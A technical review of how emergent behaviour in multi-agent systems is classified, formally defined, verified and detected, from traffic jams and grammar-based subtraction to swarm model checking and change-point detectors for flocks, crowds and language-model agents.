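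- **Simple** emergence is predictable from the parts and how they fit together. An aircraft's controlled flight needs wings, engines and a control system, and engineers can calculate how these will work together.
- **Weak** emergence is expected, and the design allows for it, but nobody can predict its exact level from the components alone.
- **Strong** emergence is unexpected. It first shows up in a simulation, in a test or, worse, in use.

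The handbook's example of strong emergence is the blackout of 2003, when a cascade of shutdowns cut power across parts of the United States and Canada. The handbook uses the term for behaviour that people did not foresee. Philosophers reserve it for behaviour that could never have been foreseen, so they would not apply it to the blackout, whose causes an official task force later described in a report.

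Vega and Nowzari mention a version that sorts behaviours by whether an observer can predict, explain or reproduce them. It adds a fourth class, "spooky" emergence, presumably for behaviour that meets none of these criteria. As with the surprise test, a behaviour can change class as people learn more. Engineers partly want this to happen, because once a behaviour has surprised them in one test, they can plan for it in the next.

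Fromm claims that his four types would stay the same if one sorted by predictability instead of feedback. The Game of Life, the grid of live and dead cells from Bedau's work, seems to be a counterexample. Fromm puts all its patterns in Type IIIa, which he describes as unpredictable or chaotic, but one of them, the glider, is easy to predict. It is a group of five live cells that returns to the same shape every four steps, one square further along a diagonal, so anyone can calculate where it will be on an otherwise empty grid after any number of steps.

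Researchers also disagree about how to classify the game as a whole. In *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, Schmickl (2022) found that a model built up from the microscopic level failed to predict some of the game's large-scale properties. Models that track only averages predicted them, but only after Schmickl had fitted those models to completed simulations. Schmickl sees this as strong emergence, as the title indicates. By Bedau's definition it is weak, because running the game produces those properties, even if a simplified model cannot predict them. Fromm adds a further class, Type IV, and uses a working computer built from the game's patterns as a toy model of it.

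### Which mechanism produced it

Vega and Nowzari cross the three types of emergence with three mechanisms, and list research topics for each combination. Some of their entries are:

| Mechanism | Nominal | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order from disorder | Entropy, temperature | Phase transitions, protein folding | The transition from quantum to classical physics |
| Causality | Kinematics, mechanistic explanation | Feedback loops, agent-based models | Downward causation, mental causation |
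| Self-organisation | None | Cellular automata, synchronisation | Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness |

They leave one cell empty because self-organisation, in their view, always involves more than nominal emergence.

The table works better as a guide to the literature than as a way of classifying a behaviour. A flock could go in any of the three rows, because it forms order from random headings, its members affect one another through feedback, and nobody directs it. The table gives no rule for choosing which row to use. It would still help readers who want to know how physicists, ecologists and roboticists have each studied flocks. Vega and Nowzari complain that separate fields keep rediscovering and renaming the same ideas.

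Vega and Nowzari also differ from Fromm on where to place downward causation, the influence of the whole on its parts. They list it under strong emergence, while Fromm uses it to define weak emergence.

### Whether the designer wants it

The simplest scheme divides emergent behaviour into good and bad. Chen and colleagues call cooperation and efficient task allocation positive emergence, and collisions, deadlocks and system failures negative emergence. In *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, a work on networks of independent computer-controlled machines, Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues also consider whether the designers expected the behaviour. This gives four combinations, of which the dangerous one is unexpected and harmful behaviour.

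Deadlock used to be classed as harmful and unexpected. Suppose one booking program locks the payment record and then the seat record, while another locks them in the opposite order. Each program runs correctly alongside copies of itself. If the two run together, one may lock the payments and wait for the seats while the other locks the seats and waits for the payments, and both then wait forever. Early programmers could not explain these halts. A full explanation appeared around 1970, and students now learn how to prevent them, so Kopetz and colleagues regard deadlock as harmful but expected. They want designers to move as many behaviours as possible from unexpected to expected.

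Expecting a behaviour is different from predicting when it will happen. Kopetz and colleagues point out that if two programs request the same lock at the same instant, nobody can predict which will get it, even in theory. The halt can still be fully explained.

People usually agree on whether a behaviour is good or bad once they agree on what the system is for. Reynolds wanted flocking on screen, while Singh wanted to avoid it over the plume. The label therefore depends on both the behaviour and the goal, and it doesn't indicate how the behaviour arises.

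### One traffic jam under every scheme

A jam can form on a busy motorway without an accident or roadworks. One driver brakes slightly, the driver behind brakes a little harder, and cars further back come to a stop. Cars leave the front of the jam while others join the rear.

The same traffic jam can defensibly be placed in three of Fromm's types, depending on what the observer looks at. Kopetz and colleagues mention the build-up of a jam as an example of a causal loop, in which the cars make up the jam and the jam restricts the cars. That would make it Type II, and IIb while the jam is growing, because each stopped car helps to stop more. Someone who looks only at single drivers sees each one react to the car ahead, which is a chain reaction, or Type Ib. Someone who watches for an hour may also see drivers hear about the jam and take another road, which damps its growth and makes it Type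 IIIa.

| Scheme | Class of the jam | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback (Fromm) | Ib, IIb or IIIa | Whether the jam counts as acting on the drivers, and how long one watches |
| Predictability (Page) | Weak or strong | Whether the road's planners expected it |
| Type (Vega and Nowzari) | Weak | Evidence that the drivers do not react to one another |
| Mechanism (Vega and Nowzari) | Any of the three | Which aspect one wants to study |
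| Value (Chen and colleagues) | Negative | Whose goals count |
| Value and expectation (Kopetz and colleagues) | Harmful; expected or unexpected | What the planners knew, and whose goals count |

The first and third rows conflict most clearly. Vega and Nowzari call emergence weak as soon as one agent's motion depends on another's, so by their definition a line of falling dominoes is weakly emergent. Fromm uses the domino effect to illustrate Type Ib, because the dominoes act only on one another and no larger whole acts back on them. A paper that reports "weak emergence" in traffic therefore needs to state whose definition it uses.

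Fromm, Boukehila, and Kopetz and colleagues do not report any test in which several people independently classified the same behaviours, so their work does not show how often users of these schemes agree. Vega and Nowzari write that two observers of the same system at the same moment can disagree about the type of emergence and even about whether there is any. Their own division between nominal and weak emergence would probably produce the most agreement in such a test, provided that the observers could see the agents' program.

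## Can emergence be identified by formal comparison of the whole with its parts?

Researchers who have the agents' program can try to identify emergence without relying on an observer's judgement. They can work out what each agent would do alone and what the agents do together, then look for anything in the second result that is missing from the first. This treats emergence as what remains when the sum of the parts is subtracted from the whole, and most of the difficulty is in defining that sum.

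### Agents as grammars

Aleš Kubik set up this subtraction in *Toward a formalization of emergence* (2003), using formal grammars. A formal grammar consists of a starting symbol and a set of rules for rewriting strings of symbols. Its language is the set of all finished strings, called words, that the rules can produce.

*A Note on Emergence in Multi-Agent String Processing Systems* (Freund, Kelemen and Păun, 2003) describes two small grammars that produce more together than separately. The first has one rule, which replaces A with aB. The second has two, which replace B with Ab or b. Alone, the first grammar turns A into aB and stops because it has no rule for B. The second turns B into Ab or b and also stops. Separately, the two grammars produce only three words: aB, Ab and b.

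When both grammars work on one string, starting from A, the first replaces A with aB. The second turns this into either ab, which is finished, or aAb, which the first can turn into aaBb, and so on. Together they produce ab, aabb, aaabbb and every longer word of this kind. None of these is among the three words the grammars produced separately.

In Kubik's method, each agent is a grammar, and the shared string is a tape that represents the environment. A word on the tape describes one state of the whole system. Call W the set of words that the agents can reach when they act together, and P the set that results from running each agent alone and combining their words. The emergent words are

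E = W − P

that is, everything in W that is not in P.

Kubik combines the parts by laying one agent's word over another's. An agent's symbol replaces the symbol for a free cell. If two agents occupy the same cell, only the symbol from the upper word is kept. P contains the results for every choice of words and every stacking order.

### Two robots in a corridor

In a corridor of three cells, robot a starts at the left end and robot b at the right. A dot marks a free cell, so the starting word is a·b. At each step, a robot moves from its end to the middle or from the middle back to its end, except that when both robots are at their ends, only a moves. Each robot has a lamp that is on whenever the other robot is in an adjacent cell. A capital letter stands for a robot with its lamp on.

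From a·b, robot a enters the middle and both lamps come on, which gives ·AB. Robot a then moves back as b moves in, which gives AB·. The words ·AB and AB· then alternate forever.

| Set | Lamps recorded | Lamps left out |
|---|---|---|
| Robot a alone | a··, ·a· | a··, ·a· |
| Robot b alone | ··b, ·b· | ··b, ·b· |
| P, the parts combined | a·b, ab·, ·ab, ·a·, ·b· | a·b, ab·, ·ab, ·a·, ·b· |
| W, the whole | a·b, ·AB, AB· | a·b, ·ab, ab· |
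| E = W − P | ·AB, AB· | None |

The system shows emergence if the modeller records the lamps and none if the modeller leaves them out, although the robots take turns in exactly the same way. The sets list which states occur but not their order. The subtraction also omits anything that interaction prevents. By waiting, b avoids a collision in the middle cell, but the collision words ·a· and ·b· are in P and not in W, so they are not in E.

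Whether a word counts as emergent also depends on how the modeller combines the parts. Suppose we combine only words that the two robots would write at the same time step. Each robot, when alone, is at its end on even steps and in the middle on odd steps, so P shrinks to a·b, ·a· and ·b·. The words ·ab and ab· are now emergent, even without lamps. The robots have not changed, so the objection that the answer depends on how one adds up the parts is correct for this method. Luong (2014), in *Grammar-Based Set-Theoretic Formalization of Emergence in Complex Systems*, reports that Kubik chose this way of combining words because there was no better choice.

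Luong models deadlock between two programs that compete for two resources, and records the holder of each resource as part of the environment. Under Kubik's rule for combining words, one environment symbol overwrites another, so P never contains the state in which each program holds one resource. The deadlock would therefore be emergent. But if the modeller recorded the holder as an agent's symbol, it would replace only the symbol for "free". P would then contain the deadlocked state, and the deadlock would no longer be emergent. For these programs, Luong avoids this problem by combining their possible moves in every order, instead of adding up the parts, and looking for unfinished states from which neither program can move.

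Veloz (2021), in *Goals as Emergent Autopoietic Processes*, makes a similar objection from biology. A living cell produces itself using only what its components already do, provided the right pathways are active. Veloz concludes that some emergent behaviour is part of the combined behaviour of the parts, so the subtraction would remove it.

### Can the sum be given a better definition?

Freund and colleagues use formal language theory to look for a less arbitrary way to define the sum of a system's parts. They fix a list of standard operations, such as merging two languages, joining their words end to end, or repeating them. A system is emergent only if no series of these operations can build its language from the languages of its parts.

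The language ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on is still emergent by this stricter test. The standard operations can build only regular languages from finite ones, and a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise any regular language. No such machine can check that two runs of letters are equally long when there is no limit on their length.

Whether a system counts as emergent still depends on the list of allowed operations. For example, one agent's words might have equal numbers of a's and b's, followed by any number of c's, while a second agent's words have any number of a's, followed by equal numbers of b's and c's. If the two together produce only words with equal numbers of all three letters, the system is emergent under the standard operations. But if the list also includes intersection, which keeps only the words that two languages share, the system's language can be built from the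 agents' languages and the system is no longer emergent. Freund and colleagues accept this dependence and define several grades of emergence, one for each list of operations.

They also propose counting how many levels the system's language lies above those of its parts in a hierarchy of languages. On the standard five-level hierarchy, the languages of colonies, which are groups of very simple grammars, lie two levels above those of their parts. On a finer hierarchy the difference is infinitely many levels, although Freund and colleagues think this result is only partly justified, because the finer hierarchy does not count symbols exactly as colonies use them.

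This is better than leaving the sum unstated, because a result such as "emergent relative to these operations" is a mathematical statement that anyone can check. The approach is harder to apply to robots, because someone must first describe their behaviour as a language, and it is not obvious what joining two robots' words end to end would mean.

### Ducks and geese

Kubik's example was the Game of Life, in which each cell has one agent, all agents are of one type, and none moves. Szabo and Teo (2015), in *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, extended the method to less restricted systems. They gave each agent a type with its own attributes and rules, and treated position and velocity as attributes so that agents can move. They also allowed agents to enter and leave, although each experiment they report keeps the number of agents fixed.

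Szabo and Teo's main test was a version of boids, the simulated flock, with equal numbers of ducks and geese on a grid of 8 by 8 cells. Ducks fly up to two cells per step and geese up to three. Birds avoid all nearby birds but match speed and group only with their own type. To find W, they ran the simulation until a state repeated. To find P, they ran each bird alone and combined the results.

In one run with ten birds, the system passed through twelve different states before repeating itself, and all but the starting state were emergent. Szabo and Teo do not regard these eleven states as an emergent property in themselves. They defined a flock as at least five birds of one type flying together, each next to another of its type, and found that ten of the eleven states met this definition. The method can therefore find emergent states without a description of flocking, but someone has to supply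 one to identify which of those states contain a flock. The method also needs the agents' complete rules and a starting state.

They then varied the number of birds, with random starting positions, and ran each experiment ten times.

| Birds | Words in P | Emergent states in W | Share of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 767 | 6 of 13 | 46% |
| 6 | 70,118 | 12 of 18 | 67% |
| 8 | 509,103 | 9 of 13 | 69% |
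| 10 | 13,314,066 | 23 of 26 | 88% |

The share in the last column mostly reflects how much the birds have disturbed one another, which is higher when more of them occupy the 64 cells. It does not measure the amount of flocking. A bird alone never changes its velocity in this model, and velocity is part of the word, so if a single duck swerves once to avoid a goose and keeps its new course, every later state counts as emergent, whether or not any birds flock.

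The cost is a more immediate problem. If all the agents move, the worst-case size of P grows as

(number of cells)ⁿ × (states per agent)ⁿ

for n agents. The calculation for ten birds took about an hour, and nearly all of it went on combinations that never occurred in the run. Szabo, Teo and Chengleput (2014), in *Understanding Complex Systems*, had already noted that many such combinations are illegal states, and called the computation unfeasible.

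Szabo and Teo therefore stopped calculating P. For each state in W, they measured how far the birds' positions differed from the starting positions, excluding any change that would have occurred if each bird had flown alone. They averaged these differences over all the birds, expressed the result on a scale from 0 to 1, and called it the degree of interaction. They counted a state as emergent if its degree of interaction was above 0.1. This method let them analyse 1,024 birds on a 128 by 128 grid in about nine hours. It classified 4,060 of the 4,072 states as emergent, compared with 95 of 133 for four birds on the same grid.

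The shortcut avoids having to decide how to add up the parts, but the answer now depends on the threshold. In Szabo and Teo's figures for 64 birds on a 16 by 16 grid, 218 of 220 states are above 0.1, 186 are above 0.3 and only 3 are above 0.4. Szabo and Teo give no independent reason for choosing 0.1. They also acknowledge that the shortcut covers only direct interaction, so it would not suit ants that influence one another through scent left on the ground.

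Szabo and colleagues also examined drawing a graph of which agents are interacting and comparing it with graphs from systems already known to show emergence. This requires a collection of cases that people agree are emergent, so it loses the main advantage of Kubik's method.

### Behaviour as a complex event

Chen, Nagl and Clack began with a behaviour that somebody had already seen. In their 2009 formalism, as Luong summarises it, an event is a change of state. A simple event happens when an agent carries out one rule once. A complex event can join two events, simple or complex, that meet a constraint on their timing, their location or the components involved, so long patterns can be built from short ones. An expert defines the emergent behaviour as a complex event, and the analyst then searches the record of a run for the simpler events that produced it.

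In the example of the two robots in the corridor, "robot a enters the middle" and "robot b enters the middle" are simple events. If b enters the same cell exactly one step after a, the pair forms a complex event that we can call a handover. A series of handovers is turn-taking. Kubik's subtraction did not detect this behaviour when the lamps were left out, but the event definition detects it because it includes the order of events.

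The method detects the handover only because we defined it in advance, so it cannot discover a behaviour that nobody has thought of. The constraints can also change the result. If b may enter at any time within ten steps of a, many looser sequences will also count as handovers.

The definition also does not compare the group with its parts. Two robots following fixed timetables, one step apart, would produce the same handovers without ever reacting to each other. The analyst could distinguish them from the original pair only if the record also showed which rules the robots had carried out, because only the original robot b has a rule for waiting.

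*EB-DEVS* (Foguelman, Henning and colleagues, 2020) builds the macro level into the simulation. The modeller writes a function that calculates a macro variable from the agents' states, and the agents can read the result while the simulation runs. Foguelman and colleagues do not want modellers to write the emergent property itself into the model, because then nothing would emerge. But the modeller must still decide in advance which macro variables to calculate.

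### How many agents does a property need?

Engineers often know exactly what behaviour they want and need a guarantee that it will occur. Model checking can prove that a property always holds because it covers every run that the rules allow, whereas a simulation follows one run at a time. Most such checks apply only to a fixed number of agents. *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) points out that rules that keep ten flying robots in formation might fail when an eleventh joins.

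They therefore call a property emergent if there is some number t such that the property holds in every swarm of t or more agents. In symbols, if S(n) is the swarm with n agents and φ is the property, then

S(n) ⊨ φ for every n ≥ t

where ⊨ means "satisfies". They call t the emergence threshold. Their procedure takes the agents' program and the property, and returns a threshold or the answer that none exists. The threshold need not be the smallest one.

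No procedure can check every possible swarm one by one, and the general problem of verifying systems of unlimited size is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case. Kouvaros and Lomuscio narrow the problem by restricting the robots and by fitting the procedure to the property being checked. Their robots are identical, move on a finite grid, and react to which actions their neighbours perform but not to how many neighbours perform them.

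Kouvaros and Lomuscio write the property as a formula and count how deeply its statements about time are nested. For example, "at all times, a robot that begins to forage knows that it will sooner or later bring food home" has a depth of 2, one for "at all times" and one for "sooner or later". They show that if two swarms differ only in how often they repeat some cycle of states, and both repeat it often enough, then any formula up to a given depth is either true of both or false of both. If all swarms above a certain size are equivalent in this way, checking one of them shows whether the rest have the property.

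Kouvaros and Lomuscio prove that the procedure is sound and complete for their model, so any threshold it reports is genuine, and it will find a threshold if the property has one. They illustrate it on Beta, an algorithm that makes robots gather. In *Formal Verification of Opinion Formation in Swarms*, they also build a single finite model that simulates swarms of any size, and use it to check rules by which robots reach a consensus.

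*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extends the method to agents that perceive their surroundings through a neural network. Its worked example, a game in which agents guard a colony, makes the threshold easier to see. Each agent starts with 2 points of health and dies at 0. At each step, an agent that guards loses 1 point, and an agent that rests gains 1 if another agent is guarding. If nobody guards, every agent loses 2. An agent with 2 or more points may guard or rest, but an agent with 1 point can only rest.

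A lone agent dies within two steps. If it rests first, it drops to 0. If it guards first, it drops to 1 and then has to rest with nobody on guard. Two agents can survive indefinitely by taking turns. One guards while the other rests, which leaves them with 1 and 3 points, and then they swap and both return to 2. Any further agents can rest. So the property "for every agent, some course of play leaves it alive after two steps" fails for one agent and holds for two or more, which makes 2 a threshold. But "every agent is alive after two steps, whatever the agents choose" has no threshold, because a colony of any size dies out if all its members rest at the start.

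The definition fits engineers' needs better than it fits the ordinary idea of emergence. A property such as "no robot ever leaves the arena" may hold for swarms of every size, including a swarm of one. It would then have a threshold and count as emergent, although it is not collective. Flocking that occurs with 10 to 50 robots but breaks down in larger swarms has no threshold, so it would not count.

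Verification requires the most prior knowledge: the program of every type of agent, a model of the environment and the exact property to be checked. The objection about combining the parts applies less here, because the procedure compares complete swarms of different sizes and never adds up agents that were run alone. But the modeller still has to decide how the agents fit together. Kouvaros and Lomuscio assume that all robots update at the same moment, and a guarantee proved on that assumption may fail if some robots lag behind. Engineers can test that assumption on the real robots, whereas they could not determine by experiment which way of adding up the two robots in the corridor is right.

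## How can emergence be detected in data from a running system?

Verification requires the agents' program, but an observer of real robots, cars or crowds often has only a record of what they do. A detector has to use that record to determine whether a group behaviour has begun, preferably soon enough for someone to act. In 2020, Foguelman and colleagues noted that simulation researchers mostly identified emergent properties after a run had finished, and that fewer had worked on live systems.

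### Comparing snapshots with a known flock

*An Architecture for Identifying Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent Systems* (Birdsey and Szabo, 2014) describes a program that compares a running simulation with one that already showed the behaviour. The program divides a run into short intervals and draws an interaction graph for each. Every agent is a point, and an arrow between two agents is labelled with the number of their interactions in that interval. The program then calculates how far the graph is from a reference graph, taken from 20 boids that had formed a flock.

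The measure is the Hausdorff distance. For each agent in one graph, the program finds the nearest agent in the other graph, and keeps the largest of these distances. It repeats this in the other direction and takes the larger of the two results:

HD(A,B) = max{h(A,B), h(B,A)}, where h(A,B) = max over a in A of the smallest d(a,b) for b in B

The positions come from the end of the interval, so they would not show a flock that forms and breaks up within one interval. Birdsey and Szabo therefore added an "active" distance, which first moves each agent closer to the agents it interacted with most. With 20 birds, intervals of five time steps and runs of 1,000 steps, the smallest active distance to the reference flock was 3.58, against 154.44 for the ordinary distance. They also identified flocking among 50 birds using the 20-bird reference. Each calculation took less than two milliseconds, which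 is fast enough for live use.

But a smaller distance does not make the active version more accurate. The active version moves interacting agents closer together before comparing them with a tight flock, so it may shrink the distance for any group that interacts a lot. Birdsey and Szabo give no alarm threshold or false-alarm rate. Their formula also uses raw positions, so a flock with exactly the same shape as the reference but 100 units away can have a distance of 100, while birds scattered loosely around the reference could score much lower.

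### Compressing the recorded motion

Another method needs no reference flock. When birds fly together, one bird's path reveals a lot about the others' paths, so a program can compress the record of their movements. *Singular knee identification to support emergence recognition* tests for this in four steps:

1. Put the agents' coordinates in a table, with one row for each coordinate of each agent and one column for each time step.
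2. Subtract each row's average and rescale the rows so that all of them vary by the same amount.
3. Split the table into shared patterns of movement by a standard technique, singular value decomposition. Each pattern gets a number, its singular value, which is larger for stronger patterns.
4. Plot these values from largest to smallest, find the "knee" where the curve stops falling steeply, and measure the angle there.

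If the agents' positions are pure noise, no pattern dominates, so the curve is almost straight and the angle is close to 180°. The angle is sharper when a few patterns account for most of the motion, because the curve drops quickly and then flattens.

The study ran 25 simulations of each of 11 kinds of motion, each with 50 agents and 500 time steps. The angle was about 180° for pure noise, 150° for one kind of random velocity and 120° for one kind of random acceleration. It was generally lower for more ordered motion, such as flocking. The study also used software to track 18 real birds across 41 frames of a phone video. Their angle fell between those for random velocity and random acceleration, so by this measure a real flock was less ordered than simulated agents that accelerate at random and ignore one another.

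The video's short length may explain this. A matrix of pure noise with m rows and n columns has singular values between about 1 − √(m/n) and 1 + √(m/n). That range is 0.55 to 1.45 for the simulations, but 0.06 to 1.94 for the video, which has 36 rows and 41 columns. The wider range makes a pattern in the video hard to distinguish from noise.

A sharp knee also doesn't show that agents interact. In one of the simulations, each agent follows its own formula to spiral inwards, regardless of the others. When the study matched the simulations to the length of the bird video, more than 60% of the singular values lay outside the noise range for both these spirals and the flocking models.

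The study found no single angle that could serve as a threshold. In cellular automata, grids of cells similar to the Game of Life, an angle of about 140° corresponds to highly regular patterns and one near 180° to chaotic ones. The method also cannot show when a behaviour started, because shuffling the frames does not change the singular values. An analyst could apply it to successive short stretches of the recording, but shorter stretches widen the noise range.

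### An alarm with a chosen false-alarm rate

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-rank Subspace Change-point Detection with Application in Monitoring Robotic Swarms*, developed a related idea into a live alarm. They assume that the data are noise until some unknown moment, when a few shared patterns appear. At each time t, their program estimates the strongest patterns from a window of neighbouring observations and calculates Zₜ, the strength of the current observation along those patterns. It then updates a running total:

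Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁) + Zₜ − Δ

The constant Δ lies between the usual values of Z before and after the change, so the total tends to stay near zero before the change and climb after it. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold. Statisticians call this method a cumulative sum, or CUSUM.

Suppose the data have ten dimensions, the window covers 50 observations, and two patterns appear that are as strong as the noise. By Lee and colleagues' approximation, Z averages 2 before the change and about 3.4 after it. With Δ at 2.5, the total tends to fall by 0.5 per step before the change and rise by about 0.9 per step afterwards. The total would take roughly 36 steps to reach their threshold of 30.82. The program also has to wait for the 50 observations in the window.

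Lee and colleagues chose thresholds that should produce one false alarm per 5,000 observations on average. In simulations with no change, the average ranged from 4,951 to 5,065 observations per false alarm. They compared the method with a detector from 2020 that uses only the strongest pattern in the current window. The new method detected changes much faster when the patterns were weak, but the older one was sometimes faster when they were strong.

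These rates come from artificial data in which each observation is independent of the last. A robot's position is usually close to where it was a moment earlier, so the same threshold might produce more false alarms on real trajectories. Lee and colleagues also apply the method to swarm data as an illustration, but they measure its false alarms and delays on the artificial data.

### Learned detectors

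All these methods require someone to collect every agent's data in one place, which may be impractical for a city's cars. In 2017 O'Toole, Nallur and Clarke published DETect, in which each agent uses a linear formula to track its relationship with its neighbours and sends a report when that relationship changes. When the number of reports rises significantly, DETect signals that a group behaviour has formed or dissolved.

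Chen, Du and Wang (2024), in *A Hierarchical Framework with Spatio-Temporal Consistency Learning for Emergence Detection*, replaced the formula with neural networks and added a layer that records where the changes occur. Their detector works at three levels:

1. **Agents.** A network summarises the recent positions and velocities of an agent and its neighbours. The agent scores how much this summary has changed since the last step, and combines the result with its neighbours' scores.
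2. **Regions.** A grid divides the area into regions, and a monitor adds up the scores in each region.
3. **The whole system.** A second network summarises the regions and signals a change when this summary differs enough from the previous one.

Each agent shares only its score. The networks train without labels by learning to give similar summaries to neighbouring agents and to moments close in time, so an abrupt difference between summaries suggests that something has changed.

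Chen, Du and Wang tested the detector on simulations of 150 flocking birds, 382 pedestrians who form lanes as they walk in opposite directions, and 2,522 cars on Manhattan's road network. They also put four other neural methods into the same three-level structure. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real changes the detector finds. An alarm counts as correct if it comes within 20 steps of a real change, and a perfect detector scores 1.

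| Test system | DETect | Best of the four other neural methods | Chen, Du and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Pedestrians | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Cars | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

The other methods score nearly as well on pedestrians and cars, so the three-level structure may matter more than the particular networks. When Chen, Du and Wang removed the system level, the score for birds fell from 0.78 to 0.67.

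The traffic result, an F1 score of 0.39, is poor. It could mean that about six in ten alarms are false and the detector misses about six in ten changes. Other combinations would give the same score, so a traffic controller cannot work out from it how many false alarms to expect.

In *On Multi-entity, Multivariate Quickest Change Point Detection*, Kor, Gaikwad and colleagues (2025) designed a detector for crowds whose members agree to share motion data from sensors such as those in phones. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it, on normal movement only. It reconstructs unfamiliar movement less accurately, and the size of the error becomes that person's deviation score. The detector pools these scores at each moment and applies a cumulative sum to the result.

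The pooling method affects which changes the detector picks up. If everyone in a crowd of 100 has a score of 1 and five people's scores then jump to 10, the mean rises only from 1 to 1.45, but the variance rises from 0 to about 3.8. Kor and colleagues tried both the mean and the variance, as well as a method that compares the whole distribution of scores.

The detector doesn't need a description of the group behaviour, and it works even when people join or leave the crowd. But its network examines each person separately, so it could miss a change that affects only how people move relative to one another, such as two streams of walkers sorting themselves into lanes while everyone keeps a normal gait. It could also raise an alarm when a loud noise makes everyone run, even if nobody reacts to anyone else.

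### Clustering heatmaps

In *Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Target Acquisition*, Sharma, Zaroukian and colleagues (2022) wanted to tell behaviours apart rather than find when they start. They trained three pursuers and one evader with reinforcement learning, then replaced the pursuers with simple programs. "Chasers" head straight for the evader, and "interceptors" head for the nearest point where they can cut it off. Four combinations of these, plus the original team, gave five conditions with 1,000 episodes each.

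They divided the arena into a grid and counted how many time steps the evader spent in each cell during each episode. A 5 × 5 grid turns an episode into a list of 25 numbers. They used principal component analysis to plot these lists in three dimensions and see which episodes clustered together. The 5 × 5 grid separated the conditions best. With 400 or 10,000 cells, the original team's cluster merged with another.

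The evader circled widely when its original opponents chased it, with an average radius of 0.75 to 0.85. Against the simple programs its circles were tighter, at 0.50 to 0.55, and fell into two distinct groups. Tests with a trained agent's training partners could therefore miss behaviours that appear only against new opponents.

Ten standard classifiers identified the condition from the heatmap with accuracies of 96.2% to 98.7%. This shows that the evader moved differently against different pursuers, but not that a program can recognise emergence. The heatmaps cover only one agent, and the simple pursuers ignore their teammates. The heatmaps also omit the order of events, so clockwise and anticlockwise circles look the same.

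In *Emergent behaviors in multiagent pursuit evasion games*, Xu and Dang looked at coordination between pursuers instead. They defined six basic actions, such as flanking and ambushing, which give 21 combinations for a pair of pursuers. To identify emergent behaviours, they used k-means clustering, which sorts unlabelled records into a chosen number of groups. Their trained pursuers succeeded in 99.9% of 1,000 trials, but this figure doesn't measure how well the clustering worked.

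### Which agent do the others respond to?

Clustering shows that behaviours differ but not which agent influences which. In the box-pushing experiment, Chen and colleagues examined the trained networks directly. Let g(i,j) be how strongly agent i's action responds to a small change in agent j's state, which they calculate as a gradient. Each agent's net dependency value is

Dᵢ = Σ [g(j,i) − g(i,j)], summed over all other agents j

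Suppose agent 1's state affects the states of agents 2 and 3 with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5, and their states affect agent 1's with strengths of 0.2 and 0.1. Then D₁ = 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.8. The agent with the highest D is the leader at that moment.

Agent 1 started directly below the box, agent 2 to the right and agent 3 to the left. In the two main tasks, the team had to push the box up between two obstacles and then turn towards a target. The leaders were:

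| Target | Pushing up | Passing the obstacles and turning | Final push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | Agent 1, steps 0–11 | Agent 2, steps 12–37 | Agent 1, steps 38–49 |
| Top right | Agent 1, steps 0–12 | Agent 3, steps 13–28 | Agent 1, steps 29–49 |

This pattern makes physical sense because an agent has to be on the right of the box to push it left, and agent 2 started on that side. The same applies to agent 3 when the box turns right. But when Chen and colleagues repeated the training for the top-left target with six random starting settings, agent 1 led throughout in three of them.

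The changes of leader are more informative than the claim that a hierarchy emerged. Chen and colleagues count a hierarchy whenever one agent's dependency value is higher than another's. The three values always sum to zero, so there is no hierarchy only when all three are exactly zero. Untrained networks with random settings would almost certainly pass this test too. The test would be more meaningful if it compared trained with untrained networks or required a minimum gap between the values.

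### When only the answers are visible

Operators of language-model agents often see only the agents' answers because they cannot inspect the networks. Bridgeford and Helm (2025), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, developed a test for such cases. They created 99 agents that imitated members of the US Congress, each with access to its member's tweets up to a given date. For each of 14 such dates from 2018 to 2024, they asked every agent 100 questions about public health, 25 times each.

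Their program converts the answers into lists of numbers and places each agent on a map, where agents that answer similarly are close together. The distance between an agent's positions on two dates shows how much its answers have shifted. To check whether a shift could be due to chance, the program mixes the answers from both dates, divides them at random into two groups and measures the distance again. It repeats this many times, and a real shift should be larger than nearly all the random ones.

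In simulations, the test gave false alarms for 5% to 10% of agents that had not changed, although its intended rate was 5%. A variant reached the intended rate but was slightly less likely to detect real changes. Bridgeford and Helm accepted the higher rate in the Congress experiment because reducing it would have quadrupled the computation required.

The shifts in the health answers tended to be larger near April 2021, the middle of the first two years of COVID-19 (rank correlation 0.51, p = 0.014). The control questions were about general politics and about candy and chocolate. The correlation was weaker for politics (0.34, p = 0.11) and almost zero for candy (0.01, p = 0.96). These results are good evidence that the test can detect a response to a real event, but they are not evidence of emergence among the agents, because the agents never talk to one another. Any interaction took place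 among the politicians who wrote the tweets.

### How do researchers know when a behaviour really began?

To say that a detector is late or wrong, researchers need some other way to know what happened. The studies used very different standards.

| Study | Standard for the right answer | Gives a moment of onset? |
|---|---|---|
| Birdsey and Szabo | A reference run in which the birds had flocked | No |
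| *Singular knee identification to support emergence recognition* | The type of motion in each simulation | No |
| Lee and colleagues | The step at which the artificial data change | Yes |
| Chen, Du and Wang | Jumps in a chosen macro variable | Yes |
| Kor and colleagues | The time of a simulated incident | Yes |
| Sharma and colleagues | Which pursuers the researchers had used | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Phases of the task, seen in a replay | Only roughly |
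| Bridgeford and Helm | The start of the COVID-19 pandemic | Only roughly |

Chen, Du and Wang were the most careful in identifying when a group behaviour began. They tracked the number of pedestrian lanes, congested road segments and grid patches without birds. They then used algorithms with access to the whole run to find jumps in these numbers, and checked the results by hand.

The choice of macro variable still affects the score. Birds may align before they bunch together, and the number of empty patches reflects only the bunching. The score could therefore count a correct detection of alignment as a false alarm. The simulation also switches the birds' rules, so they align during some periods and move randomly during others. Detecting that switch may be easier than detecting a flock that forms gradually under fixed rules.

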